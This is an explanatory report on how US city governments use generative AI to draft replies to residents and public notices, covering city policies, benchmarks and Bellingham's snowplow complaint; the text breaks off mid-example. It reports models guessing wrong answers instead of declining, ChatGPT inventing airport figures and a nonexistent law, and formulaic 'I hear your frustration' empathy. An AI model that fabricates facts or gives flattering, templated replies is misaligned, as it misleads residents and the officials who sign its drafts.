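# How city governments use generative AI to write to the public

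## What cities write with AI and how the tools work

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or audio in response to instructions. It reached a mass audience when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and city employees soon began using it for routine writing such as replies to residents, press releases, notices and web pages. Some cities have since given their staff tools such as Microsoft Copilot, and a few let the software answer residents directly. The City of Boston's *Guidelines for Using Generative AI* (2023) were among the first rules for this work in a major American city, and many other cities now have their own.

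Residents act on what a city tells them. If a city wrongly tells someone that a parking permit lasts 14 days, that person may park for 14 days and get a ticket.

### Who writes a city's messages

A constituent reply is a city's answer to a resident's question, request or complaint. A public communication is anything a city publishes for residents in general, such as a press release, notice, web page or social media post. Both often go out under the name of someone who did not write them.

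The City of Baltimore's *Mayor's Office of Correspondence and Constituent Services* explains that staff record a resident's concern and pass it to the responsible agency, which decides what to do. The staff take no position on whether a complaint is justified. The same office prepares the mayor's greeting letters, certificates and proclamations. People who request one can submit draft language, which the office may revise, so the recipient of a letter signed by the mayor may have written its first draft. Ghostwriting of this kind long predates ChatGPT. It also means that the person writing a reply may work in a different office from the people who know the answer.

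Press releases have a shorter approval chain, which varies by city. In Richmond, Virginia, the office of the mayor's press secretary prepares, approves and issues them (City of Richmond, 2019). Under the City of Moreno Valley's *2025 Communications Plan* (2025), the California city's communications division writes them, and the City Manager's Office gives input and approval. Most of the subjects Moreno Valley lists are uncontroversial, such as awards, ribbon-cuttings, grants and retirements. West Valley City's *Public Relations* rules, in Utah, divide authority among several officials but require the City Manager's approval for any release with implications for legislation or administrative policy.

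Under the City of Milpitas' *Media Interview Requests and Public Communications* (2025), a public information officer drafts and issues the California city's official statements and consults the departments that know the subject. The process changes in emergencies. Police and fire have their own officers because they must speak from the scene. Emergency notices are short and almost entirely factual. When Boston issued a heat advisory in August, the banner on the city's website was one sentence with the dates, the expected temperatures and the mayor's name.

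City departments quickly accumulate social media accounts, so some cities control them centrally. The communications office in Ann Arbor, Michigan, keeps a list of approved accounts and their passwords, and can edit or remove posts. City web pages are usually unsigned.

In a small city, one person may do all of these jobs. Lee Spell manages Kingsland, Georgia, which has about 20,000 residents, and often does the work of a communications officer, grant writer and in-house lawyer too. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) drew on the history of Spell's free ChatGPT account, which contained 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Spell had used it for laws, policies and communications.

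### How common the use is

The best national figures come from the polling company Gallup. Makridis reports in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* that 43% of US public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the last quarter of 2025. The share was 17% in the second quarter of 2023 and 28% a year later. Only 21% used AI daily or several times a week. The private-sector shares were 41% and 25%. The public-sector figures combine federal, state and local employees and cover AI of every kind, so they give only a rough idea of AI use in city halls. They are also a year old. *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (Semafor, 2026) reports that Gallup's figure for all US workers had reached 52% by the second quarter of 2026, and that those who used AI did so mostly for writing and editing or for research.

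The New York State Association of Counties (NYSAC) surveyed 299 county employees around the turn of the year for its *New York County AI and GenAI Productivity Survey* (2026). Of these, 63% used at least one generative AI tool, and four in five of those users used ChatGPT. The sample is small, averaging about ten people for each of the 29 counties.

The City of Boston's *Ensuring the Responsible Public Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* gives the results of a spring 2025 survey that asked city employees how they wanted to use generative AI, how familiar they were with it and what training they preferred. The survey left out school, police, fire, public health and library staff, and more than 20% of the remaining employees responded. About six in ten respondents had tried generative AI, and one in four used it weekly at work. They were most interested in using it for writing, summarizing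 and data analysis. Their most common worry was inaccuracy, which 68.5% named. *Cities across the US are embracing AI guidelines for local government workers* (Gross, 2025) reports that 60% of respondents to the same survey used AI weekly, but the city's own account is the better guide. Even the city's figure may be too high, since employees interested in AI had more reason to respond.

Santiago Garces, Boston's chief innovation officer, told Gross that most current use was drafting memos and proofreading emails, with some data analysis and coding. One department had made a 20-second video on trash disposal with a Google video model. It cost about $30 in credits, compared with a preliminary quote of around $20,000 for ordinary filming.

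Since then cities have begun to give their employees AI tools. Smart Cities Dive reported that San Francisco offered Microsoft Copilot to its workforce after a pilot with more than 2,000 employees. The City of Boston now requires basic training before employees get access to its tools. San Francisco's Copilot is a city-approved tool, meaning one that the city has built, or has contracted for and vetted. Spell's free ChatGPT account in Kingsland is a consumer tool, which an employee uses without a city contract.

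### Three ways of dividing the work

Proofreading an email, drafting a memo and answering residents without staff involvement are uses of AI that differ in where the facts come from and who could catch a mistake before a resident reads it.

One way employees use AI is to paste in an email they have written and ask for a shorter or friendlier version. The employee supplies the facts and can compare the two texts, but the rewording can still change what the message conveys. Spell once asked ChatGPT to reword an email "without sound like we broke the law", a request about substance as much as tone.

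In another arrangement, an employee supplies a question or a few notes, the AI tool drafts a complete message, and a person sends it. The draft may include facts that the employee never looked up. The city then depends entirely on human review, which means that a person checks AI output before the city uses it.

Some city AI tools answer the public without anyone checking the answers first. Boston has an AI search on its 60 most visited web pages, built on Google's Gemini model, that summarizes information from several city pages. The city warns users that the search can "occasionally provide unexpected results". New York City's chatbot for business owners is a better-known example.

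### How a model turns a prompt into a draft

ChatGPT and Copilot both run on language models, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers adjust the numbers using an enormous amount of text until the function is good at predicting the next piece of any passage. They then train it further on instructions and scored answers so that its output reads as a helpful response. According to Boston's 2023 guidelines, the models "predict what the language, text, or video that satisfies the prompt should be".

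The prompt is the instruction and material that a person gives to the tool. For example, a resident of the fictional city of Eastfield writes that her sister is coming to stay for two weeks, and asks how to get a visitor parking permit and what it costs. An employee pastes the email into a chatbot with web search switched off and types "Write a friendly reply."

The tool combines the employee's request with standing instructions that the employee does not see, then splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The tool picks a token, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. Many current models first generate long working notes, which developers call reasoning, in the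 same way.

When the draft reaches "A visitor permit costs $", the model gives 10, 15 and 25 each a fair probability and "banana" almost none, because it has processed many parking pages from other cities. Suppose the tool picks 15. The finished reply thanks the resident, gives a price of $15, says the permit lasts up to 14 days, and points her to an online form. It reads just like a good reply from Eastfield, but Eastfield charges $10, its permits last seven days, and it has no online form.

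A false statement like this one, which the tool presents as fact, is called a hallucination. The model generates the invented price the same way it generates the friendly greeting, without checking the number against Eastfield's fee schedule. Fluent writing doesn't show that the price is right, because the model learns the style of city letters from thousands of examples but Eastfield's fee from one page, if that page was in its training text at all.

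A model can also decline to answer, and how developers score models affects how often it does. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, blames guessing on the usual grading, which rewards right answers and doesn't penalize wrong ones. Suppose a guess has a chance *p* of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and a blank earn 0, a guess earns *p* on average, so guessing beats leaving a blank whenever *p* is above 0. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, a guess earns *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average, and beats a blank only when *p* is above one half.

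### How often current models guess

The firm built a test around that penalty. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its first version: 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, each with one short, exact answer. The model gets no documents and no search, and the instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident. A second model sorts the answers into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. The "hallucination rate" is then

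incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

So the rate leaves out every question the model got right. It measures how often, when the model failed to produce the right answer, it gave a wrong one instead of declining or answering in part. The current version, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* sets out, has 3,000 questions that the firm keeps private. In the autumn of 2026 the leading models scored very differently on it:

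| Model | Developer | Tested | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October 2026 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |

The November figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the October figures come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). When the October article appeared, Google had released Carbon only to selected users, so few city employees could have used it.

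A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of a model's answers are false. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, and the number of errors can be calculated from the two figures. Out of 1,000 of these questions, Claude Opus 5.5 would get about 650 right and 170 wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon would get about 580 right and fewer than 50 wrong. An employee drafting a reply might be better off with Carbon, because it declines to answer more often, and the employee then has to look the answer up. But a low rate alone proves little. A tiny model called LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, at 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

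The hallucination rate also depends heavily on the test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and, later the same day, 2%. Artificial Analysis measured 50% for the same model. Neither test contains anything like Eastfield's parking rules. The Artificial Analysis test is probably the closer match to an employee's unaided prompt, since a small city's fees are the sort of fact a model is likely to lack.

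### What grounding changes

Grounding means giving the tool chosen source documents and telling it to answer from them. The employee in Eastfield pastes the city's visitor permit page into the prompt and adds "Use only this page." According to the page, a permit costs $10 and lasts seven days, and each household can buy up to four a year at the clerk's counter with proof of address. The new draft explains that the sister's two-week visit will take two permits, for $20 in all, and that the resident should bring proof of address to the counter.

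The loop that produces the text is the same, but the prompt now contains "$10", which makes 10 by far the most likely number to follow the dollar sign. The employee also gets a page to check the draft against.

Grounding does not correct errors in the source page. If the council raised the fee to $12 in July and nobody updated the website, the draft will repeat the old $10 fee with the city's authority behind it. Gaps are harder to notice. Eastfield's page doesn't cover whether a household may use two permits back to back, so a draft telling a resident that she can is based on a guess. When the tool finds the source pages itself, as Boston's search does, it can also pick the wrong one.

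Models also still misread long documents. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on a test in which models work from 100 professional PDFs, 4,592 pages in all, with evidence scattered through text, tables, footnotes and exclusions. Experts wrote the criteria for each task, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, met all of them on 33.2% of the tasks. The test documents are more like a zoning code or a city budget, with its tables and exceptions, than a one-page permit notice, which is much easier to work from.

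## Deciding which messages and tools to allow

A city that lets its staff write with AI has to decide which messages they may draft with it and which tools may handle which information. These are separate decisions. An evacuation notice contains nothing private, but a mistake in it could lead to deaths. A clumsy reply to an email about an overdue water bill does little damage, but the email contains a resident's name, address and debts. Boston, San José, San Francisco and Seattle have rules for both decisions.

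### From trying chatbots to approving them

Boston started by encouraging its staff to experiment with generative AI. In *City of Boston Interim Guidelines for Using Generative AI*, Garces (2023) invited employees to try ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, on practice tasks such as writing a memo or a job description. Garces asked them to check the facts, disclose the use of AI and keep private information out of prompts. As a rough test, they were to leave out anything they wouldn't want to put in a public place. Garces expected formal policies to replace the guidelines later.

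Boston dates the full rewrite of its policy to January 2025 and revised it on March 6, 2026. The policy has three classes of tool. Employees may use any kind of data with "City-Developed" tools, which city staff build and maintain. They may use only data of low or medium sensitivity with "City-Approved" tools, which outside companies make and which come with a contract on privacy and security. The general term "city-approved tool" covers both classes. Everything else is an "External" tool, which employees may not use for city work. Drafting a memo in a free chatbot account, as the 2023 advice allowed, would now break the rules. Employees must take training for both kinds of city tool, and the city reviews the course every year.

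Loter (2023) issued Seattle's interim policy, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in City of Seattle*, for every department a month before Boston's guidelines appeared. A permanent policy followed that October. In September 2025 the city adopted POL-211, which covers all types of AI. Both the October policy and POL-211 require employees to get AI tools through approved procurement channels, according to the City of Seattle's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Program*.

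Seattle approves AI tools in several steps, which its technology department, Seattle IT, describes to the city council in the *Artificial Intelligence Usage Report* (2026). A department that wants to test a tool fills in a form describing the problem and the expected benefit. A staff group then considers whether AI suits the problem and whether the city already owns something that would solve it. Senior officials from the main departments, the mayor's office and the budget office decide whether the test should go ahead. The city then reviews the tool's design, security and privacy, runs the test and evaluates it. By April 2026 the city had 22 approved AI products in use, including Jasper, which two departments use to write public text in a consistent voice.

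### What employees may type into which tool

The main reason to move away from consumer tools is that residents' emails contain personal information. The Eastfield employee, for instance, pasted a resident's whole message into a chatbot, including the name and family news. If the chatbot is a consumer tool, the company behind it may keep that text, train later models on it or lose it in a breach. The City of San José's *Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) cites a ChatGPT breach in March 2023 as an example of this danger.

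San José employees who don't have a city-issued AI tool may not enter anything into a chatbot that the city couldn't release to the public. The city specifically warns against copying an email thread into ChatGPT. Under these rules, the Eastfield employee could still ask for help with the wording, but would have to describe the question without identifying the person who asked it. In January 2025, San José began issuing licenses for a business version of ChatGPT, and approved employees face fewer restrictions when they use it.

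San Francisco sets different data limits for different AI tools. The City and County of San Francisco's *San Francisco Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) allow employees to put data up to Level 4 into Copilot Chat but only up to Level 3 into ChatGPT Enterprise, where a higher level means more sensitive data. Health information may go only into tools whose vendor has signed a business associate agreement, the contract that US health privacy law requires. Employees need department approval to use a consumer tool, and even then they may not enter city data.

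A contract mostly gives a city control over its data. San Francisco's contracts restrict vendors from training on the city's data, and the approved tools have passed a cybersecurity assessment and support the city's duty to keep public records. But a contract doesn't ensure accuracy. Without the right source page, Copilot can invent Eastfield's permit fee just as a free chatbot can, and San Francisco warns its staff that its approved tools still make factual errors.

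Even a well-known product can fail a city's review. Seattle started a ChatGPT pilot in November 2025 and paused it indefinitely on February 10, 2026. Seattle IT had found that the way ChatGPT connected to Microsoft's compliance software in its government cloud did not meet state and city data-handling rules.

Some Seattle employees used ChatGPT for emails, presentations and grant applications without authorization, according to chat logs released under public records law and cited in *Seattle mayor pumps the brakes on the city's AI chatbot adoption* (Sanford, 2026). Seattle IT tried out monitoring software to find unapproved AI tools, or "shadow AI", and it detected 38 of at least 56.

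Bellingham, a smaller city in the same state, has been more permissive. Howays' *Washington Cities Use AI for 80% of Tasks Amid Policy Uncertainty* (2025) reported that Bellingham staff had used AI on grant applications worth $7 million, while Everett restricted employees to Copilot. One argument for leaving employees some choice is that people learn what these tools are good for by using them, much as Garces argued in Boston in 2023. Another is speed. Seattle spent from August 2025 to February 2026 testing a single chatbot and training staff to use it, and AI companies now release new models every few weeks. Plenty of city writing also contains nothing private. A grant application or a post about leaf collection gives a chatbot company little that the city wasn't going to send out itself.

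These arguments hold for public material but not for a resident's email, and an employee in a hurry won't always notice which kind of text they are pasting. A strict rule also costs less than it used to, because most local governments already pay for a Microsoft 365 subscription that includes Copilot Chat, and they can require staff to use it.

### Seattle's trial of Copilot

Seattle has published more than most cities about how it chose its main tool. Between September and November 2025, 500 employees in two groups tried Copilot Chat, which can draft, edit and summarize text. Seattle IT found that 83% of participants saw business value in it and 79% had a good experience. Participants reported saving an average of 2.5 hours a week.

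The savings are the participants' own estimates. Sanford reports that 185 of the 500 users answered the survey. Those who liked the tool were probably more likely to reply. If the other 315 saved no time, the average across all 500 would be 2.5 × 185 ÷ 500 hours, or about 55 minutes a week. The true figure probably lies between that and 2.5 hours, though people may also misjudge how long a task would have taken without the tool. The figures also don't measure whether the finished emails were better or whether somebody else had to spend time correcting them.

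Seattle IT had also set targets for its pilots: at least 80% of users should find business value, and at least 80% should rate the experience positively. Copilot met the first target and missed the second by one point. Pilots are supposed to measure accuracy, with audits for bias and hallucination, but for Copilot the department mentioned only "occasional inaccuracies" and gave no rate. That is a large gap for a tool that staff will use to write to residents. The department still declared Copilot ready for the whole city.

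Mayor Bruce Harrell approved the launch before leaving office in December, according to GeekWire, and the city planned it for late February 2026. His successor, Katie Wilson, paused it. A spokesperson told Sanford in March that the new administration wanted the city's direction on AI to reflect its own priorities, and did not point to any fault in Copilot. The 500 testers kept their access.

The pause ended on May 4, when Wilson opened Copilot Chat to all city employees and began blocking AI tools that the city had not reviewed. In *Seattle's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Vision* (City of Seattle, 2026), Wilson argued that "burying our heads in the sand" would not stop people from using AI or help the city meet its duties on privacy, transparency and records. Employees do not have to use Copilot. Wilson also promised a public register of the city's AI tools and, over the next several years,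 an auditing process modeled on work in the European Union.

Portland, Oregon, may instead freeze the purchase and expansion of AI. McNamara (2026), in *Portland Police Use of Microsoft Copilot Under Review*, reports that the city council was due to consider the proposal on December 2. The freeze would last until the end of 2027 unless the city first got its new data and privacy office running and passed a law on AI. Existing contracts could continue until they expire, and cybersecurity tools and basic functions such as spell check would be exempt. Portland's staff already draft and summarize with a basic version of Copilot Chat. The proposal is based on the view that the city cannot yet judge the risks of what it buys, which is a fair worry because the new office has no data officer to review technology contracts.

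### Rating the message

The choice of tool determines where the resident's data goes. The cities must also decide whether AI should write the message at all, and they differ more on that question.

The City of Boston bans only some uses of generative AI. Employees may not use it to decide who is eligible for a service or benefit, to produce misleading content, or to impersonate someone without that person's explicit consent. They need the consent of the city's language office to translate vital documents. The city has separate guidelines for common tasks and strongly recommends that staff contact the technology department about any use those guidelines don't cover. Departments may add stricter rules.

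San José rates both the harm that would follow if the information in a prompt reached the wrong people and the harm that could come from using the output for a decision, task or service. By the second measure, internal messages and brainstorming are low risk, while official documents and messages are medium risk. Uses that spread falsehoods in the city's name, deny people due process or create serious legal trouble are high risk, and staff need the IT department's approval for them.

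The scheme is sensible, but the document contradicts itself. The City of San José lists public memos, social media posts and job ads under "mid-risk" uses, then says under each heading that the task is high risk because the public will read the result. If employees followed the document literally, they would need IT approval to post the city's own sample, a "cute tweet" reminding families about Walk and Roll to School Day.

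A change of labels probably explains the discrepancy. The change log for April 2025 records a move to low, mid and high, but another passage still describes a scale of mid, high and intolerable. If every label moved down a step, the old "high" is now "mid", and a public memo needs several rounds of editing but no special permission. The leftover label causes a more serious problem in the general rule on adverse impact, which rates any use that can alter someone's rights, freedoms or access to services as "at least high risk". That rating requires thorough review on the old scale, but on the new one it bans the use unless the IT department approves it.

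San Francisco rates risk mainly by audience. It considers internal emails, memos and summaries low risk when staff use approved tools. Cambridge, Massachusetts, also treats them as low risk. San Francisco rates drafting anything for the public as medium to high risk, the same category as supporting enforcement decisions. That category is too broad to help an employee much in judging a particular message.

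The City and County of San Francisco has a useful rule that staff should use AI for public-facing work only if they have "deep subject-matter expertise" and can judge the output. Under this rule, a clerk in the permit office could use AI to draft a letter about visitor parking, because the clerk would notice a wrong fee. A writer in a correspondence office like Baltimore's probably could not use it for that letter.

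### Five messages under the rules

Suppose employees want AI to help with five messages: a reply to a resident who reported a pothole, a post about a concert in the park, an answer to someone asking whether she qualifies for a discount on her water bill, an evacuation notice, and a condolence letter from the mayor. On a plain reading of the cities' rules, the messages fall into the following categories.

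| Message | Boston | San José | San Francisco |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pothole reply | Allowed, in a tool cleared for the resident's data | Mid risk; personal details only in a city-issued tool | Medium to high risk |
| Concert post | Allowed, in a tool on the city's list | Listed as mid risk, described as high | Medium to high risk |
| Benefits question | AI may not decide who qualifies | High risk if the answer affects access to the discount | AI may support the decision but never make it |
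| Evacuation notice | No specific ban | Mid risk as a public message, arguably high | Medium to high risk, because it concerns safety |
| Condolence letter | No specific ban, but the mayor may have to consent | Staff should ask whether AI is appropriate | No specific rule on tone or occasion |

In Seattle, the first question for all five messages is whether the city has reviewed the tool. An employee could use Copilot Chat for any of them and would be responsible for checking the output. A rule like this is easy to remember, but employees have to work out for themselves that the evacuation message needs more care than the concert message.

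The pothole reply and the concert post are easy cases. For the pothole, the employee mainly has to keep the resident's details in the right tool and check that the draft doesn't promise a repair date nobody has set.

Bans on using AI to decide who gets benefits are harder to apply than they seem. An employee who has looked up the rules and decided that the woman qualifies can ask AI to word the letter without breaking any city's rule. But suppose the employee only asks for a general explanation, and the draft says the discount is for residents over 67 when the real limit is 65. The woman is 66, so she never applies. AI has not formally decided her case, but the effect is the same. Boston's ban on using AI to determine "access to" benefits could cover this, although an employee drafting a routine reply might not think of it as a determination.

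Writing evacuation notices is a poor use of AI, even though none of the four cities bans it by name. A notice needs a place, a time, a route and perhaps a shelter address, all of which have to come from the emergency staff. AI could save a minute or two of typing, but someone would have to check its text when staff are busiest. A city would do better to write a template in advance, with AI's help if it likes, and fill in the blanks during an emergency.

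### Accurate but unfit

In February 2023 an office at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee emailed students after a fatal shooting at Michigan State University. The message urged them to look after one another, and a line at the bottom credited ChatGPT. The university apologized after students became angry that a message about caring for each other had come from a machine, not that it contained factual errors.

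Garces told Boston's staff that spring not to use generative AI for sensitive topics, alluding to a criticized announcement about a shooting. Boston's current policy does not include that instruction in its list of banned uses. The City of San José cites Vanderbilt by name and asks employees to consider whether AI suits the purpose of an email, but it places this warning under low-risk uses. Under San José's two questions, a message of sympathy counts as low-risk because it may contain no private data and doesn't change anyone's access to services, though it can still hurt the people who receive it.

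Mayors' letters have long had ghostwriters, and a grieving family rarely gets the mayor's own words. But a staff member who drafts a condolence letter has to find out who died and think about what to write, and that attention is most of what the family receives. An employee could give the tool all those details and rework the draft with care, but the letter may be only five sentences long, and this would take about as long as writing it unaided. Boston's old ban on sensitive topics was simple, and the city lost almost nothing by it.

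### Cities without a policy

Many smaller cities have no formal rules for using AI. According to Howays, staff in Washington cities were using ChatGPT for emails, grants and policy research without formal AI policies. The same article cites a Center for Digital Government survey in which 80% of state and local IT leaders worried about unclear rules. Sanford reports that some local governments in Washington have simply told staff to use Copilot and avoid other chatbots.

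Without a specific rule, it is hard to establish afterwards whether an employee did anything wrong. Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025) describes a complaint about a Seattle police sergeant who had used tools such as ChatGPT to help write emails and internal reports. The sergeant was cleared of wrongdoing. The watchdog then urged the police department to write an AI policy, since it had none of its own.

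A small city can start with the templates that the GovAI Coalition publishes for any agency to adapt, including an AI policy and a fact sheet for vendors to complete. San José founded the coalition, through which public agencies share rules for AI and experience of using it. In April 2026, Seattle IT put the coalition's size at 900 organizations and expected it to become a nonprofit during the year.

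The fact sheet may be the more valuable of the two, because a small city can write "use only approved tools" in an afternoon but has little idea what to ask before approving one. San Francisco's departments have to find out from vendors what data trained the system, how accurate it is, what conditions make it perform worse, how the vendor tested it for bias, and whether the vendor may train on the city's data. With a standard form, a vendor can answer such questions once for many cities, and a town of 20,000 gets answers it might not have the bargaining power to demand alone.

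Someone still has to read the answers. Seattle has an AI officer, a review group and a committee of senior officials to do this, but in Kingsland the city manager would have to do it on top of their other work.

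## Drafting a reply to a resident

Some of the best evidence of how city employees use AI to answer residents' emails comes from Washington State, where the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX used records requests to get thousands of pages of chat logs containing employees' prompts and ChatGPT's answers. They published two articles on the logs on August 31, 2025, focusing on Everett and Bellingham, the cities that answered the requests fastest.

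### What the logs contain

Most of the ChatGPT logs described in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) are routine. Staff debugged code, formatted spreadsheets and summarized meeting notes. Many asked ChatGPT to improve the tone of an email, and one employee in Everett wanted a letter rewritten in the mayor's voice to be "a little more collaborative and less aggressive".

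Others requested whole messages. An assistant to Bellingham mayor Kim Lund asked ChatGPT for a letter supporting a grant application by the Lummi Nation, a Native American tribe, and told it to "include some facts about violence in native communities". About half the sentences in the letter Lund sent matched the output fully or partly. Everett mayor Cassie Franklin sent a congressman a letter about police drones written entirely by ChatGPT from a three-sentence prompt. She later could not remember whether her staff had told her this. An Everett employee also used ChatGPT to generate letters of support from other officials and organizations for a housing grant. The city submitted 23 letters, almost all identical to ChatGPT's versions.

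Some drafts changed a lot before they were used. ChatGPT wrote a speech for Franklin to give at a regional transit meeting, but video shows that the speech she gave only vaguely resembled it. Lighter material, such as an Instagram post for the first day of spring, needed fewer changes.

ChatGPT also invented things, and staff often noticed. In work on a city plan and an internal policy, it made up passenger figures for Bellingham's airport and cited a state law that does not exist. Franklin said she wasn't worried about AI in Everett's own city plan because so many people oversee it, but only one person may read a reply to a resident before it goes out.

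Bellingham staff used ChatGPT to answer emails on topics including parking, traffic and a homeless camp. When an older resident wrote that he could not afford his utilities, an employee pasted in his email and asked for "a sympathetic response". The reply thanked him for sharing his concerns "so clearly and thoughtfully" and said, "I hear your frustration." A man who can't pay his bill mainly needs to know whether the city offers a discount or a payment plan, which someone has to look up. Washington's guidance for state agencies advises against drafting with AI on sensitive topics that need "a human touch", and this email was probably about one.

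"I hear your frustration" is close to a formula in AI-written replies. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares how three language models and human writers with a background in psychology answered 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support. Raters found the models' answers more empathic, scoring them about 4.2 on average, compared with 3.7 for the human answers. The models usually restated the problem, told the person that the feeling was understandable, and then gave advice or information. A template built on this pattern fitted 83% to 90% of the models' answers, and 60% to 83% in a second sample, while the human answers varied more. The models rarely asked the person a question.

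Reddit posts differ from complaints to a city. Still, the raters judged each answer on its own, and a resident who writes to the city twice, or compares letters with a neighbor, may like the first letter but notice that the second is similar.

### The snowplow complaint

*As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* (Sanford, 2025) documents one Bellingham reply from start to finish. Heavy snow fell on the city in February 2025. Bre Garcia, a recent college graduate, set out for her job at a printing company but soon turned back because snow covered her street and she did not feel safe. She lived on what she considered a major arterial and had assumed the city would plow such roads first. She saw private plows clearing parking lots but no city plows on the streets.

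Garcia emailed the Public Works department that she had tested her car "and potentially my life" on unprepared roads. She hoped her complaint would reach the right place and the city would give more priority to "the actual streets that need it".

A city communications official replied that evening, saying crews had made multiple trips to Garcia's street. The official conceded that "conditions may not have been ideal when you needed to travel" and expressed regret for any difficulties. Garcia found the reply a little dismissive, as if nobody had read her email.

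The log shows that the official copied Garcia's email into ChatGPT and asked for a reply that would acknowledge her concerns but tell her that the city "did have crews out plowing". ChatGPT wrote all but four words of the final reply.

The reporters later sent Garcia a screenshot of her email in the official's ChatGPT history. "I was totally dismissed," she said. She wondered "if anybody actually sat down to seriously think about what I was saying". She granted that her complaint was fairly minor, though it concerned safety, and asked how people could trust the government with bigger issues if it couldn't respond directly to this one.

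It is unclear from Sanford's article whether the reply was false. The official's request, as Sanford quotes it, mentions only that crews were out plowing, but the reply describes several trips to one particular street. ChatGPT may have invented that detail, or the official may have supplied it. The detail may also be true, since plows could have come after Garcia turned back, or fresh snow could have covered their work. If ChatGPT did invent the trips, the official told a resident something about her own street without a source.

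The reply didn't address Garcia's complaint, at least in the passages Sanford quotes. She was complaining that a main road was unplowed when people needed it, and she wanted the city to change its priorities. Telling her that crews had been out addressed neither point. The problem began with the prompt, which asked for an acknowledgment and a defense, and ChatGPT produced both. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a newer one given the same prompt would probably write a better-worded letter with the same problem.

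Impersonal wording is the least serious of the reply's faults. Officials used stock phrases like "we regret any inconvenience" long before ChatGPT existed, and Garcia might well have forgiven a stiff letter that told her why the plow was late. She disliked the reply before she knew AI was involved, so the use of AI cannot be her only objection.

### A better procedure

Most of the work in a good reply comes before the employee opens the tool.

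The employee should start by removing personal details, which the Bellingham official did not do. The City of San José bans pasting email threads into ChatGPT because the sender wrote to particular people and the contents may be confidential. In the city's worked example, the employee describes the situation in general terms, checks the draft, and adds personal or confidential details by hand. If the recipient writes back, the employee summarizes the new request for ChatGPT in a sentence or two. San José wrote this guidance for messages to staff and trusted partners, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a resident's complaint.

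Staff may find the rule a nuisance, but it encourages them to read the email, since it is hard to summarize otherwise. However, a hasty summary can leave out what the resident cared about most. If a city has a tool cleared for personal information, an employee might do better to paste in the complaint itself, without the name and address.

Next, the employee needs the facts from the department that has them. A communications officer, for example, has to ask Public Works where the plows went. This is usually the slow part, and a drafting tool doesn't shorten it. If Public Works can't answer that day, a two-line note giving the date when the resident will get a full reply is better than a fluent letter with no facts.

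The prompt should then list those facts and each of the resident's questions, so that a missing answer is easy to spot. It should also tell the tool not to add anything. *Using artificial intelligence (AI) to help write your complaint*, which Dover District Council in England offers its residents, has a sample prompt with a sentence that city staff could borrow: "Do not add any information that I have not provided."

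This kind of instruction doesn't always work. An Everett employee who had told ChatGPT that accuracy was paramount still got unsupported claims, and then told it, "Do not hallucinate." But that employee wanted an analysis of housing data, which left a great deal to check, while anything extra is easy to spot in a draft based on a list of six facts.

The British government has built the same restriction into software. The Department for Education's *Correspondence Drafter* searches approved briefing packs for relevant passages and drafts a reply from them. If the packs don't cover the question, it is supposed to return the message "Sorry this information is not available within the briefing pack". Staff review every draft and check it again after pasting it into an email.

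The department expects drafting time to fall from about 30 minutes to one minute, and the finished tool to handle 800 of the roughly 1,000 queries that arrive each month. That would save nearly 390 hours a month, though the one-minute figure appears to leave out the review. These are forecasts, and when the department published its record in December 2025, the tool was a pilot with four documents and had not reached user testing.

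The employee should cut every sentence from the draft that would fit any complaint, and make sure that each question has an answer. The reply should carry the name of someone the resident can reach, preferably in the department that handles the subject. Garcia had hoped her complaint would reach "the right place", and a name and phone number in Public Works would have shown her that it had.

### The snowplow reply, reworked

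Some of the facts for a better answer are public. According to the City of Bellingham's current guide, *Winter Weather Preparation*, crews typically clear main arterials and collector streets first, and initially open one lane in each direction on four-lane roads. The city chooses its priority routes to keep buses, schools and emergency services running. Only Public Works can say what happened on a particular street on a given morning.

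Suppose Public Works reports that Garcia's street is a priority route, that a plow cleared it at 5:40 a.m. and again at 10:15 a.m., and that snow covered it in between. All of this is invented, as are the prompt and reply that follow. The prompt might read:

> Draft a reply of under 130 words to a resident who set out to drive to work this morning but turned back because snow covered the main road they live on. They saw private plows in parking lots but no city plows. They want to know why a main road was not clear and whether the city will give streets like theirs more priority. Use only the following facts. The road is a priority route. A plow cleared one lane each way at 5:40 a.m. and again at 10:15 a.m. Snow covered the road between those passes. The street supervisor will review the timing on Friday. Where an answer needs any other fact, write MISSING. Do not describe the resident's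 feelings or defend the city.

After editing, the reply might read:

> Dear Ms. Garcia,
>
> Your street is one of those we plow first, and it should have been passable when you left for work. A plow cleared one lane each way at 5:40 this morning, but snow covered the road again before the next pass at 10:15.
>
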